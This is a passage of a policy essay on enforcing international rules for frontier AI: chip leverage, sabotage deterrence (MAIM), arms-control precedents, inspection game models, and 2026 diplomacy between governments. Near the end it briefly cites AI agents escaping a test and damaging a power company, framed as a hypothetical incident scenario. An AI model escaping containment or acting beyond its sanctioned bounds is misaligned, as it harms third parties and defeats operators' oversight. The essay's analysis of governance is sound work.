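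The present controls also don't penalise recklessness, because they apply however carefully Chinese developers behave. To give China a reason to obey safety rules, the United States would have to offer chips in return and take them away after a violation. Belfield's proposed agreement would do this by tying chip imports to certified safety rules.

American policy on chip exports has instead changed with trade negotiations. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25% of the revenue. By then, Beijing was discouraging its companies from buying some of Nvidia's weaker chips. Losing access to American chips becomes a weaker threat to China as it learns to do without them.

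### Sabotage and force

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think governments will sabotage a rival that tries to dominate the world through superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A government might begin by secretly degrading a rival's training run, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. If every government expected this, none would try to race ahead. The three believe the great powers are already in roughly this position.

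Unlike UN sanctions, sabotage doesn't require a vote, and it could work before a training run ends. To make sabotage less dangerous, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what happens inside them.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, splits the argument into three claims, using the example of an American project and a Chinese response:

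| Claim | Delaney's estimate, if the claims above it hold |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down and does not risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three estimates gives a chance of about 25% that MAIM works as described. The estimates are personal judgements, but they show how a plan can be unlikely to succeed even when each step is more likely than not to work.

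Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research institute RAND question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A government would lose its AI project whether it gave in or was successfully sabotaged, so if sabotage had a 30% chance of failing, carrying on would be the better bet. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a government that carried on would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow the project down, and that its refusal to stop would justify stronger measures. This is a reasonable answer, but it means much of the deterrence comes from the fear of war rather than the loss of a data centre.

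The attacker also has to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the plan assumes. David Abecassis fears that AI systems could improve themselves so fast that rivals would have only days or weeks to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think such self-improvement would take months to years. They also argue that a vague red line can deter, noting that the United States has never specified which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response. But vagueness is riskier when AI improves gradually, because a government may cross its rival's line without noticing.

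Better security could make the standoff more violent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or secretly sabotage, rival states could stop them only with missile strikes. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might therefore want to avoid the highest level of cybersecurity. But Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to keep their models safe from terrorists. It would be difficult to build defences that stop every criminal group and still let a rival government in.

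Bombing a nuclear programme can damage it without ending it. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then greatly expanded a secret programme, which inspectors uncovered ten years later. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites. The strikes did severe damage, but afterwards the IAEA could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

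Sabotage also fits badly with a registry. A list of data centre addresses helps both inspectors and anyone planning an attack, so a government that expected attacks would have a strong reason to leave sites off the list.

Other writers want to make attacks less tempting. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. A country that can survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to bomb the rival's data centres. However, resilience would not penalise a government running a reckless project, which could carry on as before.

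### A breach by the United States or China

If inspectors found that one of the two countries had far exceeded a training limit both had signed, most penalties that could move a smaller state would be weak or unavailable.

| Penalty | Against a smaller state | Against the United States or China |
|---|---|---|
| Trade ban | Strong if the state depends on exports | Very costly for the countries imposing it; a narrow ban is more realistic |
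| Grey list | Raises the cost of foreign money | Little effect, because banks can't easily avoid either country |
| UN sanctions | Possible but slow | Blocked by the veto |
| Chip ban | Strong if the state has few chips | Slows China over years; against the United States, needs Taiwan and other allies |
| Sabotage | Possible, with a risk of war | Possible, with a risk of nuclear war |
| Suspending the agreement | Weak if the state could not compete anyway | Strong if both countries fear a race |

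Narrow trade penalties have worked before. In 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel. The World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them, and the European Union prepared tariffs on $2.2 billion of American goods, many of them from US states that mattered in the next election. Bush withdrew the steel tariffs in December 2003. However, the United States had little at stake in that dispute compared with the lead in AI. It later blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

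Other governments could also punish a company that a great power shelters. The European Union could fine Larkfield or ban its models even if Washington protected it, though Washington might retaliate. When the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business in September 2025, Trump threatened a trade investigation. Other governments can't use this kind of penalty against a project that a great power runs itself.

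The United States and China have better ways to hurt each other. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American carmakers and arms manufacturers need for magnets. That November, China suspended its newest restrictions for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. Each country supplied something the other could not quickly replace. Most other countries have no comparable leverage over either power. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory cut off American access to chips and the machines that make them, but both rely on the United States for their defence.

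A superpower has also backed down without being formally sanctioned. In 1983 the United States discovered a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Their missile defence treaty allowed such radars only near a country's borders and facing outwards, and this one was about 700 kilometres inside the border. Chayes and Chayes describe how the United States kept the treaty in force, raised the matter for years and linked it to progress on future arms agreements. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

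Chayes and Chayes use the case to show that a treaty can survive a serious violation. Downs and colleagues would also count the linkage to future agreements as enforcement. The linkage worked because the Soviet Union wanted the next agreement, but it took six years. The unfinished radar did little harm in that time, whereas an AI training run could finish in months.

The fastest lawful response would be for the other power to suspend its own limits. If the United States broke the agreement, China could restart the training it had paused, without needing a vote or anyone's help. The threat of this would deter an American government that feared a race, but not one that expected to win it. Carrying out the threat would also restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent, which would harm every other country.

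A treaty could first allow smaller steps, so that the injured side could respond without abandoning the whole agreement. For example, for each month that one side stayed above the limit, the other could raise its own limit by a fixed amount, until inspectors confirmed that the excess training had stopped. By the reasoning of Downs and colleagues, these increases would still have to harm the violator more than the breach benefited it, so they might need to be much larger than the breach.

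## When would joining be in a state's interest?

Governments choose whether to join a registry and enforcement body, and most penalties bind only those that do. A small model shows what a government has to weigh. It has five quantities:

- *b* is what the state gains when it and its rivals all hold back, such as a lower risk of disaster, minus the progress it gives up.
- *c* is the cost of the secrets it exposes to inspectors.
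- *g* is the extra gain from cheating.
- *p* is the chance of being caught.
- *L* is what the state loses if it is caught.

A state gains from joining and obeying if *b* is greater than *c*. As with fines on companies, a member does better by obeying than by cheating if *pL* is greater than *g*.

The numbers below are invented. They are based on the assumption that the leader in AI gains less from restraint than the follower because it gives up part of its lead. The leader also has more secrets that could be exposed and is harder to punish.

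| | Follower, *p* = 50% | Leader, *p* = 50% | Leader, *p* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from restraint, *b* | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Exposed secrets, *c* | 3 | 8 | 12.8 |
| Gain from cheating, *g* | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Penalty, *L* | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Join and obey: *b* − *c* | 9 | −2 | −6.8 |
| Join and cheat: *b* − *c* + *g* − *pL* | 4 | 8 | −8.8 |
| Best choice | Join and obey | Join and cheat | Stay out |

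At a 50% chance of detection, the leader would lose by joining honestly but gain by joining and cheating. Weak inspections can therefore attract a member that plans to break the rules. The follower would probably foresee this and stay out, because its gain of 12 depends on the leader following the rules.

Inspectors would need to see more to raise the chance of detection to 80%, so the table includes a proportional increase in the assumed loss from exposed secrets. With both changes, a state no longer gains from either cheating or joining.

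The two conditions can be combined. A state obeys only if *p* is at least *g*/*L*. If completely open inspections would cost it *s* in exposed secrets, inspections that are just strict enough cost *s* × *g*/*L*, so an honest agreement is worthwhile only if

b > s × g / L

For the follower, the right-hand side is 6 × 20/50, or 2.4, far below its gain of 12. For the leader it is 16 × 30/40, or 12, twice its gain of 6. Joining honestly would be in the leader's interest if it took the danger more seriously. Suppose mutual restraint cut the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and the leader valued avoiding one at 1,000. Its gain from restraint would then rise from 6 to 16, which is more than 12.

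### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019) study the same problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, using a fuller model in which one state may secretly arm while another watches it. The watching state can reward restraint and withdraw the reward if it detects cheating. It can also respond by building up its own arms or attacking.

In an agreement between two states, inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If any inspections thorough enough to deter cheating would also reveal too much, the two states can't make a deal.

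In the model, the two states could always make a deal if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, however tempting it was to cheat. They could make inspections so thorough that the watching state would notice any cheating at once. That state would then be no worse off than without a deal, and both would save the cost of an arms race if neither cheated. So mistrust alone can't explain why arms control is rare. The explanation must also include states' fear of what else inspectors might learn.

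A state that obstructs inspectors out of this fear can appear to be hiding weapons, as Iraq did. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, and this contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain similarly resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit their largest warships, which spies could count without inspections.

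Coe and Vaynman also find the problem in almost every Cold War negotiation they examined. Most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. The arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending better inspections could have prevented.

By this reasoning, governments could most easily agree to register what their rivals can already see. Satellites can find large data centres, so listing their addresses reveals little. Checking compliance with a limit on training runs requires evidence of what the chips compute, which reveals much more.

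### Three inspections or seven?

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven (Daley, *Proving the Negative*, 2026).

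Suppose seismographs picked up 100 suspicious events a year, of which ten were secret tests. If inspectors chose events at random, three visits would have a 27% chance of reaching at least one test, and seven would have a 53% chance. To deter cheating, the penalty would have to be about 3.7 times the gain with three visits and 1.9 times with seven. The number of visits mattered, but neither government could calculate how much doubt to accept. Daley describes both numbers of visits as political judgements.

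Opponents of the ban could also point out that a country can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Supporters replied that this would be difficult and might leave other traces. Both sides had technical evidence, but neither could prove that its standard was the right one.

The negotiators never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where a ban would have needed inspectors. Both countries kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

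An AI treaty could fail in the same way. Opponents could cite Rahman's simulation of training spread across many tiny sites, and supporters could reply that doing the largest training runs this way would be far too expensive.

### Declaring large training runs in advance

Daley applies these lessons to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute, and would ban any such run that was undeclared or unmonitored. Neither country would have to limit the size of its declared runs.

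Laboratories, cloud companies and data centre operators would keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat governed by both countries would compare these records with chip inventories, and could ask to visit a site if the two didn't match. If Larkfield, the hypothetical company with 50,000 chips, were American, China would learn of its training run before it started instead of being surprised by the finished model.

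Daley thinks both governments could want this if neither expected a short lead to become permanent. A government that expected its lead to become permanent would refuse, since warning its rival would put that lead at risk.

Data centres, like missile silos, are fairly easy to find, but one data centre can serve customers, intelligence agencies and the military, just as one fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Even limited records could show a rival how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. The rival could combine these records with satellite images and data on hiring and power use, and could search them again with better AI in a few years.

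Daley argues that better monitoring can make the secrecy problem worse. A government that fears what its rival could infer will hand over less information. The rival then becomes less sure that the government is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand stricter inspections, which increase the original fear. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) likewise finds that small satellites and AI don't always make arms control easier, even though they improve monitoring.

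In the model above, a new tool helps only if it raises the chance of detection proportionally more than it raises the harm from exposed secrets. Daley therefore wants "filterability", meaning that a device would report little beyond whether a state had complied, and that the inspected state could check what left the site. Cankaya's network taps attempt this by sending the inspector only hashes. Daley says nobody has shown that filterability would work against a hostile government.

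Daley also proposes that experts from both countries test the monitoring tools together before their governments take firm positions. Scientists did this for nuclear tests and developed methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted, but it took them two decades.

The cycle Daley describes is plausible, but no one has measured how strong it would be for AI. Governments have sometimes escaped it. Coe and Vaynman point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed inspections after the superpowers came to see inspections as less of a threat to their security.

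### Could a register make the race more dangerous?

A registry can show its members how far their rivals have got. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that this knowledge can increase the risk of disaster.

In the model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how hostile the teams are to each other.

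When every team knows every other team's capability, the winner's safety equals its lead in capability divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) are 0.2 apart in capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which gives an 80% chance of disaster. If it were more careful, the other team could overtake it by taking fewer precautions. A leader that is one point ahead can choose complete safety without being overtaken.

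When each team knows only its own capability, a strong team expects to win and can be careful. Weak teams take the largest risks, but a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. The danger is lowest when teams don't know even their own capability, in which case they all choose the same level of safety.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | Bitter rivals (*e* = 1), µ = 2 | Milder rivals (*e* = 0.5), µ = 1 |
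|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

Sharing information makes the first race more dangerous and the second safer. Nobody can choose the top row in practice, because laboratories already know a good deal about their own abilities.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If the two scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state's chance of winning is

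P = exp(m × k₁) / [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)]

Here *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that is 0.2 ahead has a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 77% if it is 6 and 98% if it is 20. In the main example, sharing information is safer than keeping it private when *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Sharing can show states that they are far apart, which makes them compete less, or that they are close, which leads them to cut corners. When *m* is lower, luck matters more and cutting corners gains them less, so finding out that they are far apart reduces competition more strongly.

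The missile race of the 1950s shows how secrecy can do harm. Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force feared that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. In 1961, when it had 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had only four. An accurate register might have slowed that race. But openness can also speed up a race. When the Soviet Union openly launched the first satellite in 1957, the Americans saw that they were close behind and sped up. The paper uses only one case for each combination of secrecy and distance between rivals, so these cases illustrate the model but do not test it.

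American and Chinese AI may be only months apart, which is dangerous if a small lead would be decisive. But the two countries can already compare each other's released models, so a register would mainly add information about unreleased ones.

There is limited evidence on how people react to falling behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers repeatedly choose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Players chose the unsafe move more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it. These patterns come from exploratory analyses done after the data failed to support the planned hypotheses, and the volunteers were not making decisions for laboratories or governments.

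The models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu also leave out the main benefit of transparency, which is that each side can respond if the other cheats, because each side chooses its level of safety only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the danger is low, the firms race. At an intermediate level of danger, they may either race or hold back together, and holding back lasts only if each firm's hidden progress is revealed soon enough. A long delay would let a cheat build a large lead before its rival could respond. In this model, a register that reveals progress promptly makes restraint easier to sustain.

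If a body could enforce a safety level of at least 0.8 on every team in Armstrong's model, the chance of disaster could not exceed 20%, whatever the teams knew about each other. A register that reveals a close race without limiting what the teams may do is more worrying than one backed by enforcement.

Another reason for a registry to keep test results and incident details confidential is that publishing them may speed up rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that warns the public about a dangerous ability. The warning also suggests that the laboratory has made progress, so a rival may speed up. In the model, adding a confidential channel makes each public warning less likely to have this effect. Ding notes that OpenAI reported starting its effort on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

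### The Baruch Plan

The nearest precedent for an international body with the power to punish reckless projects is a plan from 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the American government, presented it to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, beginning with the uranium mines. It would license less dangerous work and send inspectors into every country.

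Violators would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then settle the controls. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto.

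Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened a very secretive country to inspectors and given up its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Even after disposing of these, the Americans would have known how to build more. The Soviet Union also expected the United States and its allies to outvote it in the new authority. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

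The punishment clause made agreement even harder. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the report on which Baruch based his plan, thought talk of punishment added nothing to a treaty and would almost certainly make the Soviets reject it. If a great power broke the rules, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the treaty said about vetoes.

On 30 December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan also needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it and so keep its veto power, and it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

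A better plan might also have failed, because Stalin had already ordered a large bomb project, helped by spies in the American one, and may never have intended to give it up. The United States has no monopoly in AI like the one it had on the bomb, so it and China could at least take each step at the same time. The draft treaty on superintelligence repeats Baruch's mistake on the veto, because its council could punish either country without that country's consent.

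### What could persuade governments to join?

A treaty can be written to take effect only once the important rivals have joined. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, he replied, "I think so." In the paper's model, when the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop only if its rival does. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster. Learning sooner usually helps, but it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. A common starting date would remove that temptation.

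Under such a condition, the Montreal Protocol could take effect only when at least eleven members had ratified it and together accounted for two thirds of the world's use of the restricted chemicals. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty named 44 countries that all had to ratify it, and 30 years later it still isn't in force. For AI, the condition could be a share of the world's compute. Because only about 10% of that compute has gone to China since 2022, the treaty would need China only if the required share exceeded about 90%, and a group of smaller countries could then block it too. It would be simpler to name the United States and China as countries that must ratify.

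Offering access to chips could persuade followers to join. Suppose that access is worth 5 to the follower in the table and that it would lose this access if caught cheating. Its gain from joining rises from 12 to 17 and its penalty from 50 to 55, so the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 40% to about 36%. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offers countries without nuclear weapons help with peaceful nuclear technology.

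But more chips would also bring the follower closer to the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, finds that a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Offering computing time for approved uses, or finished AI services, would therefore be safer than offering chips that a government could redirect to a frontier training run.

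An offer of chips wouldn't persuade the leader to join, because it already controls much of the supply. Daley's warning system might, because it requires less of members. If the only way to cheat is to hide a run, the leader might gain 10 from cheating instead of 30. With a penalty of 40, a 25% chance of detection would then be enough to deter it, and inspections that strict would expose secrets worth 4 to the leader. It would join if advance warning of its rival's runs were worth at least 5. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, similarly concludes from arms control that light measures, such as monitoring requirements, are more feasible for AI than very intrusive inspections. But under a warning system, a government could declare a reckless run and then go ahead with it.

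Duties could therefore grow in phases. Members might begin by declaring their largest data centres, then add training runs, and accept inspections and limits once the monitoring tools had passed joint tests. The early steps would expose little, and a government could check that its rivals had taken each step before it took the next. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits. Such a long delay may not be workable for AI, and a country leading in AI could stop at whichever phase suited it best. To discourage this, the treaty could set the date of each phase in advance and make continued access to its benefits depend on meeting those dates.

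An exit clause makes joining less risky, since a government can leave if the agreement starts to harm its interests. But leaving can't recover secrets that inspectors have already seen, which is another reason to start with light inspections. Agreements can also expire. New START, the last treaty that bound the United States and Russia to transparency about their strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026, as Rakotoarimanga (2026) notes in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*.

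In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state can openly shut out inspectors and then start to arm. Its rivals can respond immediately, but they can no longer see what it is doing. The more notice a treaty requires before a member withdraws, the longer its rivals have to prepare. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months. If an AI treaty did the same, and a departing member started a 100-day training run on the day its withdrawal took effect, its rivals would have about 190 days between the announcement and the finished model. The year's notice in the draft superintelligence treaty would give them about 465 days, but a government that feared falling behind might refuse to sign a treaty that took so long to leave.

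## Which governments want such a body, and which refuse?

By 25 September 2026, 26 countries had called for stronger international oversight of frontier AI. The United States and China, which host most of the leading projects, had not joined them. None of the main official initiatives of 2025 and 2026 includes a register of training runs or a penalty for governments that break the rules. Governments are still arguing about whether a new body should exist and who should run it.

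### The call from Norway and Finland

In mid-September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was contacting foreign colleagues about AI. A week earlier Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had publicly warned about the speed of AI development. According to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), Støre argued that if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in.

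*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Støre texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who agreed to join within ten minutes. On 21 September the Finnish president's office published the resulting statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The first signatories came from Norway, Finland, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Finland's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), counted 22 leaders from 20 countries. Four days later, Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) put the number of countries at 26. Others can still sign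 the statement. Britain, France, Japan and India were also not among the signatories on 22 September, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

These governments control little of the hardware, since most new AI compute has gone to the United States. If an AI treaty took effect only once its members held two thirds of the world's compute, it wouldn't take effect even if every country except the United States joined.

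Some signatories have other kinds of influence. The Netherlands controls exports of ASML's chipmaking machines, and the United Arab Emirates hosts large data centres. Dependence on foreign AI also gives them a reason to want common rules. According to NL Digital Government's summary, the Dutch AI strategy aims to make the country less dependent on others and treats international agreements as necessary for managing AI's risks.

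### What the third demand leaves out

The Call's first demand is for companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before release and independent evaluation. The second is for governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. The third, which comes closest to proposing an enforcement body, is for UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

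Each verb commits governments to less than it appears to. Governments would explore creating the institution, so one could hold a few meetings, decide against it and still have kept its commitment. The institution would enable verification, which could mean employing inspectors or only publishing methods for national officials to use. States would meet when a model crossed a threshold, but the Call gives them no power to halt the project.

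The Call doesn't mention a register either, although the third demand would be hard to carry out without one. Suppose the institution sets a threshold at the ability to break into a well-defended computer network without human help, and the hypothetical company Larkfield trains a model that reaches it on day 60 of a 100-day run. If Larkfield tests the model only at the end, nobody knows for 40 days. If Larkfield never has to declare the run, the institution may not know which company to ask. If Larkfield's government hasn't joined, the company may never have to report the result.

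The vague wording probably helped to attract signatures. Germany, Kazakhstan and Kenya can agree within days to explore an institution, but a text with inspections and sanctions would have needed long negotiations. But the same vagueness means the signatures don't show how many of these governments would accept inspectors in their own data centres.

### The European Commission and Canada

The Commission already has stronger powers over AI developers than the Call proposes, at least within the EU market. An international institution could help it with projects outside that market. In September 2023, von der Leyen proposed something more modest, a global panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses evidence but does not regulate. By signing the Call, she backed exploring an institution that could also enable verification.

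Carney has gone a little further by proposing a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints, according to Zeff and colleagues. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. Governments set up that board after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate their regulators. It isn't based on a treaty and can't fine banks, but it reviews whether members have adopted its standards and publishes the results.

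The Financial Stability Board also publishes a yearly list of about 30 banks whose failure could endanger the world's financial system, and national regulators then require these banks to hold more capital. If Carney intends to copy this, an AI version could be a short register of the developers that need the closest supervision, with penalties left to governments. The board set up its list without a treaty, but it relied on the United States and other financial powers wanting similar rules after a crisis that had hurt them all.

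### The American refusal

The United States has opposed central control of AI more openly than any other major government. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, it declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that China and dozens of other countries supported. At the same summit, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

*UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that governments and companies discussed closer international scrutiny of AI at several UN meetings in September 2025. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, told the Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected attempts by international organisations to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI". Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight* notes that many countries, including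 China, supported the UN's plans.

The United States opposes even bodies with almost no power. In February 2026 it voted against appointing a scientific panel on AI that can only assess evidence, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. About a week later, at a summit in New Delhi, Kratsios again rejected global governance of AI. The United States and China both signed the summit's closing declaration, but its commitments were voluntary.

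President Trump's own statements in the autumn of 2026 were less consistent. On 14 September he called the danger of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). His tone had softened by then, but he had not endorsed any international body.

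### Would rules hand the lead to China?

The main American argument is that China would overtake a country that slowed down. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump said in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Company leaders share part of this worry. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a precautionary slowdown that month, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious security risk. Altman, who also slowed OpenAI's work, said that no competitive pressure on American firms justified recklessness.

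Competition with China is a strong argument against rules that bind only American companies. If the two countries' best models are only a few months apart, new tests that delayed every American model by six months could let a Chinese developer take the lead. The United States would then have less influence over how the most powerful systems were built, and the world might be no safer.

This argument is much weaker against a rule that slows both the United States and China. Its defenders must also argue that China would cheat and that inspectors wouldn't catch it. That fear is reasonable given today's inspection methods, but it is a reason to develop better methods before signing a strict treaty. It is not a reason to oppose declaring large data centres, most of which satellites can find anyway. Taken literally, Trump's remark about guardrails would allow an agreement that China also obeyed.

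Better inspections might still not persuade Washington. The leaders and aides who spoke to Zeff and colleagues thought the United States was reluctant to address the risks of a technology that was raising its share prices and economic growth. A treaty that limited training would put some of those gains at risk even if China complied fully.

### China's proposed organisation

China has been more willing to discuss an international institution. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it supported talks within the UN on creating one. It also objected to exclusive groups and to technological barriers that hold back other countries' AI, an objection clearly aimed at American chip controls.

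In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Chinese officials said it would help countries cooperate on research and coordinate their rules and technical standards, and would give poorer countries better access to AI. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. An action plan China published at the same time also supported safety testing and sharing information about threats.

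The proposal did not include a register of training runs, inspections of data centres or the power to stop a project. It could still contribute to a registry, since common technical standards would make entries from different countries easier to compare. The proposal might also attract governments that care more about getting AI than about restraining it. A body that gave them computing power or training could later require honest declarations in return, as Belfield's proposal does with chips, though China hasn't offered to do this.

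An organisation based in Shanghai would also serve China's national interest by giving it more influence over standards, and could bring Chinese companies customers. The US government is unlikely to let such an organisation inspect American laboratories.

At the Washington summit in September 2026, President Xi Jinping said that countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, which ABC News reported as a conciliatory remark. The Call says much the same, but China had not signed it by 25 September. The principle Xi stated is general and doesn't require Beijing to let anyone check a Chinese developer's machines.

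### The channel between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States did agree on more practical measures. After the summit, they announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Their officials had already discussed AI during trade talks just before the summit, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls candid and constructive.

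The White House calls the second part the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would next meet by November. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By mid-November, the public statements still didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

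It is unclear whether the November meeting took place. On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the two countries had launched the dialogue. Six days later, EconoTimes described the talks as still to come. Bessent may have meant only that the governments had formally set up the dialogue.

A channel could still prevent a misunderstanding. Suppose American AI agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and damaged a power company in China. Beijing might think it was under attack. The Americans could keep the incident from becoming a military crisis by quickly telling Beijing that nobody had ordered the break-in and sharing technical details to help stop it. But they would have to know about the escape first, and OpenAI took more than a week to link its agents to the Hugging Face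 incident.

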